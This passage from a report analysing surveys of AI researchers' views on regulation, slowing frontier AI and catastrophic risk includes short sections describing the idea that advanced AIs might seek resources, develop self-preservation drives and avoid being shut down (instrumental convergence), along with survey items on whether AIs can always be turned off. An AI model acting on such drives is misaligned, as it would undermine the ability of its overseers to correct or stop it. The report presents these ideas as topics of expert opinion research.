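Each person rated only seven of fourteen statements, so each percentage for researchers is based on roughly 290 people and has a margin of error of about six points. The 25-point gap on immediate regulation is much too large to be due to chance.

Researchers objected mainly to the timing of regulation. Since 78 percent rejected "never" and 40 percent opposed regulation now, at least 18 percent must have done both. Researchers were also slightly more opposed than the public to never regulating. Reporting only the 41 percent would make them sound hostile to regulation, while the 78 percent alone would make them sound eager for it.

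The forecasts don't support the idea that the gap exists because researchers think such systems are further away. The median researcher gave a 25 percent chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30 percent. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' forecasts overall.

Fear of these systems may explain a little more. Fifty-nine percent of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, compared with 46 percent of researchers. Researchers may also doubt that anyone could write a workable law about a property that nobody knows how to measure, although both groups thought it slightly more likely than not that people would be able to tell whether an AI had it. Researchers preferred to let developers act first, and their support for safeguards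 by developers was 27 points higher than their support for immediate regulation.

This result doesn't necessarily apply to AI law in general. The median researcher put the chance that any AI system already had subjective experience at 1 percent, so the question was about regulating something that most of them thought did not exist. A researcher could consistently oppose such regulation and still want strict rules for chatbots or self-driving cars.

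### Which specific measures have researchers judged?

Four measures come up again and again in debates about AI law:

- **Licensing:** a developer needs official permission before it trains or releases certain systems.
- **Audits:** outsiders check whether a developer's systems and safety practices meet a standard.
- **Incident reporting:** companies must tell the authorities when something goes seriously wrong.
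- **Compute thresholds:** a rule applies only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computation.

The published results of the 2019 governance survey, the two Axios polls, the Pew survey and the UCL team's paper include no figures on any of the four. Most of the specific measures that researchers judged in them were of other kinds, such as consent for training data and review before publication. In the October 2023 poll, Axios also asked about a national stockpile of AI chips, which 55 percent of the professors favored or leaned toward. But the stockpile was meant to prevent future chip shortages, so it would help developers rather than restrain them.

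General support for regulation doesn't show that most researchers support any particular rule. Suppose 70 of 100 researchers want stricter regulation. Thirty-five want licensing and think audits are useless, while the other 35 want audits and think licensing would protect large companies. The remaining 30 oppose both. A pollster would correctly report 70 percent support for stricter regulation, but licensing and audits would each lose a vote 65 to 35.

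Researchers may well disagree about details such as compute thresholds, since specialists have been arguing about them for some time. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites one paper on the features and functions of these thresholds and another on their limitations as a way to govern AI. But a few papers can't show how opinion divides among the thousands of researchers who have never written about policy.

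Most researchers in the survey that Sandle reported favored slowing or stopping frontier AI, but support for that broad aim does not imply support for a particular policy. A government could try licenses, limits on computation or an international treaty, and someone who wants the result may dislike all three.

The most concrete recent request from inside the leading AI companies is the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,171 employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They do not endorse a particular law. Asking the government for help doesn't necessarily mean they trust it, because competing companies may need a government to organize what none of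 them will risk doing alone. Since people chose whether to sign, the number of signatures doesn't show what share of the companies' researchers agree.

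## Do researchers want AI development to slow down?

In October 2023, AI researchers were split almost evenly between wanting faster and slower progress. According to a November 2026 press report, more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favor slowing or stopping the most advanced work. Opinion may well have changed in those three years, but the two results can't show by how much, because "slower" can mean different things.

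### The best speed for humanity

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

| Preferred rate of progress | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
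| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

In AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 researchers, about 38 percent of those who answered the question wanted faster progress and 35 percent wanted slower. Most questions went to random subsets of participants, and a gap this small could be due to chance unless roughly three-quarters of all participants answered this one.

The most common answer was "somewhat slower", but the median was "current speed", and more researchers favored faster development than slower. One could accurately report either that 65 percent of researchers did not want a slowdown or that 62 percent did not want AI to speed up.

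About 41 percent of the researchers who wanted faster AI development chose "much faster", while only 14 percent of those who wanted slower development chose "much slower". In 2023, then, very few researchers who publish at the main AI conferences supported anything close to a halt.

In the same survey, 47 percent of researchers who were asked the main extinction question gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, but only 35 percent of those asked about the pace of AI progress wanted it to be slower. If the two groups were alike, at least 12 percent of researchers saw a risk that high and still didn't want AI to slow down. Some may have thought that the danger lay well beyond the next five years, or that a delay would only postpone it. Others may have expected AI to save enough lives, for example through better medicine, that a delay would also do harm.

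### "As quickly as possible"

The 2024 UCL survey instead measured agreement with the statement "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". People can reject this extreme position for many reasons. Someone who is happy with the current speed should disagree with it, and so should someone who wants all AI research to stop immediately. Even a researcher who wants somewhat faster progress might disagree, because "as quickly as possible" suggests that speed should take priority over everything else.

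Among the AI Impacts respondents, the 16 percent who wanted much faster progress would probably have agreed with the UCL statement, and the 23 percent who wanted somewhat faster progress might have agreed or disagreed. Disagreement with the statement is therefore poor evidence that a researcher wants a slowdown. Tech Brew reports that researchers who believe AGI is inevitable were more likely to favor fast development.

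When respondents to the AAAI survey, published in March 2025, had to choose between two priorities, 77 percent chose designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23 percent chose the direct pursuit of AGI. The question didn't mention speed, so the 77 percent don't necessarily support a slowdown. A researcher who wants medical AI to advance as fast as possible, and has no interest in AGI, would have chosen the same answer.

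That reading would be misleading, because 70 percent of respondents in the AAAI survey opposed a halt to AGI research lasting until such systems can be fully and safely controlled. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47 percent put the balance of risk and benefit first and also opposed a halt. That would mean most of the 77 percent who put the balance first wanted AGI research to continue, though perhaps with more care. As with the other AAAI results, only people who had chosen the theme answered.

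### The survey reported in November 2026

The newest result comes from Sandle, who reported on November 7, 2026, that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored "slowing or stopping frontier AI development". The survey could not be found, so its organizer, sampling frame, number of responses, exact wording and full results are unconfirmed. It would be unwise to quote the result as the view of AI researchers in general.

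"More than half" could mean 51 percent or 80 percent. The respondents could be researchers who had published at the leading conferences, as in the AI Impacts surveys, or people with a particular interest in safety.

The phrase "slowing or stopping" also combines two positions that many people regard as very different. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a preference among the American public for slowing AI development but not stopping it. A hypothetical combined figure of 55 percent of researchers could mean that 50 percent want to slow down and 5 percent want to stop, which would suggest widespread caution, or that 20 percent want to slow down and 35 percent want to stop, in which case more than a third of the profession would be calling for an end to frontier development.

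The word "frontier" also matters, because the AI Impacts question covered AI progress worldwide, whereas frontier development is done by the few companies that build the most advanced systems. Most researchers who answer surveys don't work at those companies, so a slowdown at the frontier would mainly restrict other people. A university researcher could consistently want frontier models to advance more slowly and the rest of AI to advance faster.

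As with the priority of safety research, respondents judge speed relative to the current level, which changes, so a majority could come to favor slowing down without anyone changing their mind about the ideal speed. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote in July 2026, in a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, that the pace of progress "is itself accelerating". If AI now advances twice as fast as in 2023, a researcher who thought the 2023 speed was about right and still thinks so should answer "slower". If all of the 27 percent who chose "current speed" in 2023 did this, and the 35 percent who already wanted slower progress still did, 62 percent would favor slowing down.

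Some researchers surely changed their minds, in one direction or the other, after three years of new systems and several serious incidents. But one would expect faster progress alone to produce a rise from about a third to more than half, so the rise is weak evidence of growing fear.

Americans in general seem to think AI is moving too fast. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC in which 64 percent of US adults said "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". The share who wanted faster development was far smaller than among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The two surveys were three years apart and used different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

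### Who would have to slow down?

All of these results depend on what respondents imagined would happen. The table compares the proposals, along with the statement *Pacing the Frontier*.

| Source | What people judged | Who would slow down | Would rivals slow down too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The best rate of global progress over five years | All projects | Yes, by assumption |
| UCL survey, 2024 | Developing AI "as quickly as possible" | Not stated | Not stated |
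| AAAI, 2025 | Halting AGI research until it is fully controllable | Anyone pursuing AGI | Not stated |
| Survey reported by Sandle, 2026 | "Slowing or stopping" frontier development | Frontier developers | Unconfirmed |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Developing tools to control the pace | Nobody for now | Yes, through an international effort |

Whether someone supports a slowdown can depend on what rivals do. In a hypothetical example, two companies each choose whether to race or slow down. A company gets 4 points if it races while its rival slows down, 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race, and 1 if it slows down alone. An employee who cares about the company's success should want both companies to slow down rather than race, because 3 is better than 2, but should oppose slowing down alone, because 1 is worse than 2. If a survey team asked this employee "Should AI development slow down?",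 the answer would depend on which situation the employee had in mind.

The example also shows why an agreement is hard to keep. Once both companies have promised to slow down, each can improve its outcome from 3 to 4 by secretly racing. Researchers might therefore support a slowdown in principle but reject any version that relies on promises.

Some of the industry's leaders seem to hold a similar position. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favored a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Governments face the same problem. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a US Treasury official as saying that the country can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

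The AI Impacts question avoids this difficulty because respondents assumed that every project would change speed together. That makes it the clearest survey question on pace, but also the most hypothetical, since it measures what researchers would like if coordination were easy. Support for slowing down only one company or country would presumably be lower than 35 percent among the same respondents.

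*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks they see and the best ways to address them. The paper predicts that such a survey would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, though it might also reveal unexpected agreement between experts in the two countries. The survey would be more useful if it also asked whether respondents would support a slowdown that applied equally to both countries, since each government says the other would refuse or break that kind of slowdown.

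### What the signatories asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition, asks the US government for tools to control the pace of automated AI development but does not call for a slowdown. The signatories argue that society "may need the option to buy time" if AI begins to automate AI research, because systems could then improve faster than people can understand or control them.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said that "they don't want a pause". He said they want to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party. Experts told Nolan that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that could be used to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules.

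People who sign such a request can have very different hopes for it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps make it common knowledge that coordination may be needed, and he wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. In a later copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that the effort will work only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also describes some OpenAI signatories as going further than others.

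The copy of the statement with 1,171 names had 76 personal comments, so even if each came from a different person, more than nine in ten signatories gave no reasons for signing. An opponent of any slowdown in 2026 could reasonably have signed, because someone can support having the means to slow AI development without wanting to slow it.

The statement is still good evidence that more than a thousand people, including chief scientists at competing companies, were willing to sign their names to the claim that AI progress might outrun human control. A public signature can affect someone's career, so it probably reflects more thought than a survey response, which is usually anonymous. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that the organizers verified the signatories' identities. It also reports that the 2023 call for a pause associated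 with Elon Musk, unlike this statement, had no core staff from the leading companies behind it.

### From signatures to a share of staff

The signatories were self-selected, and colleagues who disagreed had no opposing statement to sign. The count is also unlikely to fall over time. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the number on the day of publication, and a later copy of the statement lists 1,386 names. The 252 additional signatories may have changed their minds, or they may have agreed from the start and heard about the statement late.

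To calculate what share of each company's employees signed, one would need the number of signatories and the number of eligible employees on the same date, and both are hard to determine. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed, and SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) notes that staff of smaller companies such as Thinking Machines and Inherent Laboratories did too. For Google, one would have to decide whether to count all employees or only those who work on AI.

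The signatories aren't all researchers either, despite SiliconANGLE's headline. They include Anthropic's head of public benefit and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, including 1,200 AI researchers, and 240 employees sign, including 180 of the researchers. Then 4.8 percent of staff and 15 percent of researchers have signed. Dividing all 240 signatures by the 1,200 researchers would give 20 percent, which is too high for both groups.

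If only half of the researchers had heard of the statement by then, 30 percent of those who had the chance to sign did so. This is arguably the most informative of the figures. It is also the hardest to obtain, because nobody records who read a statement and didn't sign it.

Even if the share of staff who signed were calculated correctly, it wouldn't measure how many agree with the statement. Some employees who agree don't sign because they never sign public statements, fear trouble with a manager, or consider this one too weak. Others may sign mainly because their colleagues have. The pressure to sign or not to sign also differs between companies. Anthropic's chief executive signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported the statement. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticized the thinking behind it on the day it appeared, according to Huxiu, although Meta's chief scientist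 had signed. If 10 percent of researchers at each of Anthropic and Meta had signed, it would be reasonable to suspect that a larger share of those at Meta privately agreed.

An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff would avoid many of these problems. With 200 answers from a large company, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points if those who answered were typical of those invited. The survey could ask separately whether employees want tools for a slowdown, a slowdown now that includes every major developer, and a slowdown at their own company even if others carry on.

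*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a survey of this kind as a step toward a conditional pledge, under which researchers would walk out once a set condition was met. It suggests counting seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It also raises the question of whether Western researchers would still take part if the two Chinese companies were left out. The answer would show how much their support for slowing down depends on rivals doing the same.

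## Which researchers are more worried?

Researchers' level of worry differs more clearly by how they think about AI than by gender or by whether they work at a university or a company. Those who consider AGI inevitable are several times as likely as other researchers to name existential risk as their main worry. Those who have thought a lot about the social effects of very capable machines give somewhat higher probabilities of disaster. Gender and employer seem to affect what researchers worry about more than how much they worry.

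Grace and colleagues published median answers to the 2023 AI Impacts survey for several groups. The table shows the medians for the best and worst outcomes of HLMI and for the extinction question.

| Group | Extremely good outcome | Extremely bad outcome | Extinction question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in Asia | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| First degree in North America | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Works in industry | 12.75% | 5% | 5% |
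| Works in academia | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Has thought more about the issue | 15% | 5% | 9% |
| Has thought less about the issue | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The extinction medians make the groups look more different than they probably are. Because hardly anyone chose a number between 5 and 10, a group's median jumps from 5 to 10 once just over half its members answer 10 or higher. The figures in the table could mean that 51 percent of Asian graduates did so, compared with 45 percent of North American graduates.

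The two groups that gave a slightly higher median probability of extinction also gave a slightly higher probability of an extremely good outcome.

### Women and men

In the UCL survey, 8 percent of women named bias as their main worry about AI, compared with 4 percent of men. Women made up 18 percent of the sample. If they answered the open question as often as men did, roughly 50 of about 670 women and 120 of about 3,000 men named bias, so most of the people who worried mainly about bias were men.

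O'Donovan and colleagues looked for such differences by gender, employer, belief in AGI, optimism and attitude to the public's understanding of AI. These five traits and the 51 codes for the written answers allow up to 255 comparisons. The team called a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. By that standard, 255 comparisons between groups that didn't differ would yield about 13 "significant" results, and the team mention no correction for this.

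A common correction for multiple comparisons is to divide the significance threshold by their number, which lowers it here from 0.05 to about 0.0002. The gender gap on bias should still be significant, because a four-point difference between groups of this size would arise by chance only about once in 100,000 comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues report that men in the 2019 survey also rated AI governance as less important than other respondents did, across the thirteen issues. But 91 percent of the respondents were men, which leaves about 47 others, and each person rated only five issues, so a typical issue had about 18 ratings from people who weren't men. The consistency across issues is more convincing than the gap on any single issue, but it is weaker evidence than thirteen independent results would be, because the same few people each rated several issues.

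In the AI Impacts survey, however, women generally expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI than men did, both good and bad. This finding comes from a random sample of 369 respondents whose details Grace and colleagues looked up. Only around one in ten were women, so it may be based on fewer than 40 women. If the finding holds, women in the field are less likely than men to expect a catastrophe, even though they are more likely to worry about bias and to want companies and governments to manage AI carefully.

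### Universities and companies

Company researchers in the UCL survey were more likely than those elsewhere to think that the public is too worried about AI's risks. They could still be worried themselves, since an engineer might think that the public is too afraid of robots taking over and not nearly afraid enough of fraud. Similar shares of researchers in each sector agreed that most people don't understand AI's potential risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

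In their written answers, 7 percent of company researchers named hype as a worry, compared with 4 percent of researchers at universities and research organizations, and 9 percent named jobs, compared with 7 percent. Hardly any company researchers named damage to the environment, compared with 2 percent of the other group.

Industry and the public sector together made up 23 percent of the UCL sample, or about 980 people, so the company group was smaller than that. The difference on hype is still very unlikely to be due to chance (probability 0.00002). The evidence for a difference on jobs is much weaker. Groups of this size would differ by two points by chance about one time in twenty, so one should expect several such gaps among 255 comparisons.

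Other surveys found little difference between researchers in industry and academia. Their median answers to the AI Impacts extinction question were the same, and in 2019 Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in how openly the two groups thought researchers should share their work. The two groups differed most on Pew's question about confidence in AI companies, but that may only be because people think better of their own employer.

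The surveys' "industry" category covers everyone from a bank's data scientists to the staff of the leading AI companies, and few respondents work at those companies. The surveys therefore can't show whether people at the leading companies are more worried than other researchers.

To find out whether staff at the leading companies have different expectations from researchers elsewhere, someone would have to ask both groups the same question. Comparing the staff with the public wouldn't show this, because AI experts in general expect more good from AI than other people do. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 73 percent of experts and 23 percent of the US public are positive about AI's effect on jobs, and 84 and 44 percent are positive about its effect on medical care.

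### Where researchers studied

In 2016, AI Impacts found that researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with a first degree from North America. The same gap appeared in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023, the 624 respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all the others combined, who had studied in Europe (499), North America (414) or elsewhere (72). The gap is one of the most reliable differences between researchers, since it has appeared in three separate samples and the 2023 groups were fairly large.

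The meaning of the gap is less clear. Grace and colleagues sorted people by where they took their first degree, so a graduate of a Beijing university who has worked in California for twenty years counts as Asian. The category also combines China with India, Japan and the rest of the continent. The gap therefore doesn't show what researchers working in China expect, and few of them answer these surveys.

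A changing mix of nationalities can't fully explain why the overall forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Even if the 2022 sample had contained no Asian graduates and the 2023 sample only Asian graduates, the 11-year gap between the two groups' forecasts would have been smaller than the shift.

Asian graduates expected HLMI sooner than North American graduates did, but were generally less pessimistic about it. They gave a median of 10 percent to an outcome that is bad on balance, compared with 15 percent among North American graduates, and they were more hopeful about an extremely good one. They were more pessimistic only on the extinction question, where their median was higher. This may be because the question also covers AI that falls short of HLMI, but the difference may also come from a few people answering on either side of 10 percent.

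### Experience and fame

Grace and colleagues checked whether fear of AI is found mainly among newcomers or a few famous people by comparing how many people in each group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

| Group | Gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All participants | 57.8% |
| More than 100 citations | 62.3% |
| More than 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| More than 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
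| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect. This fits the results for citations, a rough measure of a researcher's influence. The most cited researchers were about as likely as anyone else to see a real chance of disaster.

The share falls with each step up in years of experience, to almost ten points below the average among people with at least twenty years in the field. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years. If about half of all participants had five or more years of experience, the share among the newer half must have been around 61 percent. Researchers who have seen earlier waves of excitement about AI fade may be slower to believe in this one, or newer researchers may have had more exposure to arguments about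 risk.

The published figures don't include the size of these groups. If 150 people had at least twenty years of experience, the margin of error on their 48 percent would be about eight points, so the true gap could be small. The groups also overlap, since everyone with at least twenty years of experience is also counted in the five-year and ten-year groups.

Neither time in the field nor citations made a significant difference to when researchers expected HLMI. But Grace and colleagues tested this by dividing respondents into quarters of only 36 to 65 people, and differences of many years could go unnoticed in groups that small.

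### Researchers who have thought about the issue

AI Impacts also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines that are smarter than people. Those who had thought about them "a lot" or "a great deal" gave extinction a median probability of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent among those who had thought about them "a little" or "very little".

The difference looks very large in a second result. Grace and colleagues report that 71 percent of the 1,113 people who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10 percent, compared with 34 percent of the 621 who had thought less. For an extremely good outcome, the shares they report are 41 percent and 68 percent, respectively.

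These figures can't be right. If 71 percent of a group gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10 percent, the group's median must be above 10 percent, but the same appendix puts it at 5 percent. The figures also imply that 58 percent of the two groups combined gave a probability above 10 percent, while only 38 percent of all respondents gave 10 percent or more.

A likely explanation is that someone accidentally swapped the two figures for people who had thought more. If 71 percent is their figure for extremely good outcomes and 41 percent is for extremely bad ones, the conflict largely disappears. The share of the two groups combined with a high estimate of the worst outcome falls to 38 percent, which matches the whole sample. The 15 percent median for an extremely good outcome among people who had thought more then makes sense too.

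On this reading, 41 percent of those who had thought more about the issue saw a substantial chance of the worst outcome, compared with 34 percent of the rest. With groups of this size, the seven-point gap is probably not due to chance, but it is much smaller than the 37-point gap in the published table. Those who had thought more would also be slightly more hopeful about the best outcome, rather than much less. Before citing the 71 percent as evidence that informed researchers are alarmed, writers should check it against the survey's public data.

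### Researchers who expect AGI

In the UCL survey, 5 percent of researchers who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. About half of the respondents considered AGI inevitable and about a quarter disagreed, so the two groups gave roughly 1,900 and 900 written answers. Differences this large between groups of this size would be unlikely to arise by chance, even among 255 comparisons.

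The two results fit together, because a researcher who doubts that AGI is coming has little reason to fear losing control of it and good reason to be annoyed by people who promise it. But even among those who considered AGI inevitable, around 95 percent named a worry other than loss of control, such as misuse or fake news.

Believers in AGI were also more likely to name privacy as their main worry (5 percent compared with 2 percent). This is harder to explain, since companies can misuse personal data with or without AGI. People who expect AI to become very capable may take more of its possible effects seriously, or the two groups may differ in some other way, such as specialty or country. These explanations could also apply to the gap on existential risk.

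### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent?

Field tried to find out which beliefs lie behind disagreements about risk. The 111 experts in the sample rated nine statements, and Field looked at which answers tended to go together. Two sets of beliefs emerged:

- **AI as a controllable tool.** Future AIs will have no goals or drives of their own, people can turn them off if they misbehave, and talk of catastrophe is generally overstated.
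- **AI as an uncontrollable agent.** Sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

People who held the first set of beliefs tended to want AGI sooner. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), those who wanted AGI "soon" gave the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs" an average of 3.4, while those who never wanted AGI built gave it an average of 1.8.

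The analysis grouped statements rather than people, so it can't show that experts hold the two distinct worldviews Field describes. Taller people tend to be heavier, but people don't divide into a tall, heavy group and a short, light one. Experts could likewise be spread evenly along a line from "tool" to "agent". Many seem to have mixed opinions. Seventy-seven percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20 percent agreed with both.

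The differences between professional groups were large, as these average ratings show:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

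However, the safety researchers' ratings seem to have come from only seven people, since every average in their column is a whole number of sevenths (1.57, for example, is 11 divided by 7). The industry averages fit a group of 14 in the same way. Most of the safety researchers also came from the Cambridge fellowship program that funded Field's study. They had presumably joined it because they were already worried about AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what safety researchers elsewhere think.

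### Knowing the arguments

Field also asked the experts how well they knew four terms from AI safety theory. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. For example, a system that runs a warehouse and one that searches for new drugs would both achieve more with extra computing power, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. Each might therefore try to gain resources and avoid being shut down, even though nobody gave it those goals. Many arguments that AI could escape human control depend on this idea.

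According to the detailed results in Field's paper, 21 percent of experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 37 percent knew at least a little about it. The other 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The paper's summary instead describes the 21 percent as the share who had heard of the term. More experts knew the broader term "AI alignment problem", with 47 percent knowing it well or fairly well.

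Some of the experts must have accepted a version of instrumental convergence without knowing the term, since 51 percent agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Researchers also seem to know more about AI safety when it is defined to include everyday technical problems. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues described it as research on making systems more robust, trustworthy and obedient to their operators' intentions. Only 3 percent of their respondents said they weren't familiar with it at all, and 15 percent said they were very familiar.

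Experts who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. One of these terms was "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Among experts who knew the term well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. The first group had only about 25 members, but the 26-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce.

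Other links were weaker. Twenty-nine percent of those who knew the term "instrumental convergence" thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41 percent of the others. The smaller group had only about 23 people, so chance could easily explain the difference. Knowing the term had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, which means that familiarity accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion.

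Nine statements and four terms make 36 pairs, and about two of them should look significant by chance alone. The few safety researchers knew the terms and were worried, so they could also account for part of the pattern. They could make up as much as a third of the experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence". The evidence would be stronger if academics who knew the terms were also more worried than academics who didn't.

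### Does learning about the risks cause worry?

Field suggests that skepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, teaching researchers the main arguments should make many of them more concerned. But the correlation would look the same if worry came first. Researchers who already fear losing control of AI have a reason to read about it and will soon come across instrumental convergence, while those who find the idea silly will probably stop reading.

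Grace and colleagues raise the same problem about their own results. People who have thought more about the effects of advanced AI may understand those effects better, or they may have thought about them because they were concerned. A third factor could also cause both the thinking and the concern. For example, someone who works on the most capable systems may hear more about safety from colleagues and also see more reasons for alarm.

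Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) examined whether scientists' views of AI's risks and benefits were linked to their news consumption, political ideology and deference to scientific authority. A link between news and worry would be hard to interpret, because alarming stories could worry people or worried people could look for more stories. A link with political ideology would be a little easier to interpret, since most people probably formed their politics before their opinions about AI, but both could still reflect something else, such as a general distrust of large companies.

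An experiment can separate these explanations by randomly choosing who learns the arguments. Field included a small one in the survey. Participants rated the statements, read one of four randomly assigned texts, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about powerful technology, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell about AI that follows instructions too literally. The fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

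Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. This counts against the idea that a single good argument is enough to change an expert's mind, but it is much weaker evidence about what longer study would do. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Five minutes of reading is also very different from months of studying a field's literature. A better test would offer a full AI safety course to a few hundred researchers chosen at random from a larger group of volunteers, then compare their opinions a year later with those of the volunteers who weren't chosen.

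## How much do the answers depend on the wording of the question?

A change of wording can move researchers' forecasts by decades. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116, although the two milestones sound almost the same. Their estimates of extinction risk varied much less with the wording. But when the Forecasting Research Institute gave members of the public a different answer format, their estimates of that risk fell by a factor of several hundred thousand. Nobody appears to have tried the same experiment with AI researchers.

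### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, deciding whether to operate, making the incision and checking on the patient afterwards. With HLMI, machines could do all of these tasks better and more cheaply than people, so they could do the surgeon's job. The same is true of any other occupation, so full automation of labor should come no later than HLMI.

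Respondents in every AI Impacts survey have put the two milestones in the opposite order, with high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) before full automation. The gap also appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski published, so it doesn't come from the way the team turned answers into curves. Among people who gave dates, the median respondent put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 20 years away and the same chance of full automation 70 years away.

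Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap. They offer several possible explanations, some only in an earlier version of the paper, and each predicts something different.

| Possible explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The wording alone changed the answers | People who saw both questions together would bring the two dates close together |
| Respondents think an occupation is more than a set of tasks | The gap would remain for people who saw both questions |
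| Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption | The gap would shrink if both questions came with it |
| Respondents dated specific occupations before they dated full automation | The HLMI date would be later if respondents first considered specific hard tasks |
| Respondents had physical work in mind for occupations but not for tasks | Desk jobs would have dates no later than HLMI |
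| Respondents dated the adoption of AI by employers, although AI Impacts told them not to | Jobs that employers could automate quickly would have dates no later than HLMI |

The published results allow a rough test of some of these explanations. Before the question on full automation, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace people in four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher. They expected HLMI first, then machines that could replace surgeons, then machines that could replace AI researchers. AI research is mostly desk work, and AI companies would have strong reasons to automate it as soon as they could, so neither physical work nor slow adoption can be the whole explanation.

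Disruption to science doesn't explain much of the difference either. According to Adamczewski's figures, the averaged curve for full automation had reached only 20 percent by 2051, while the curve for HLMI had passed 50 percent. If fear of disruption caused the whole difference, respondents would have to see at least a 60 percent chance that a war or another disaster would hold back science before 2051, which few researchers are likely to believe.

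The questions about specific occupations look like a better explanation. Respondents also had to name a job they thought would be among the last to become automatable, and then estimate when all jobs would be automatable. Their most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 people), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56). People who think about a job they know well may notice how much of it would be hard to automate, which the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind.

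A result from the task questions supports the same explanation. The forecast for AI that can solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics was 27 years away, three years later than the forecast for HLMI. Because HLMI covers "every task", including that one, a consistent group would not have forecast it to arrive first. Only about 250 people answered each task question, though, so the three-year gap could be chance. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking some respondents to name the hardest task they can think of before they forecast when HLMI will arrive.

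### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for dates and the other half for probabilities. The table shows the median raw answers from Adamczewski's analysis.

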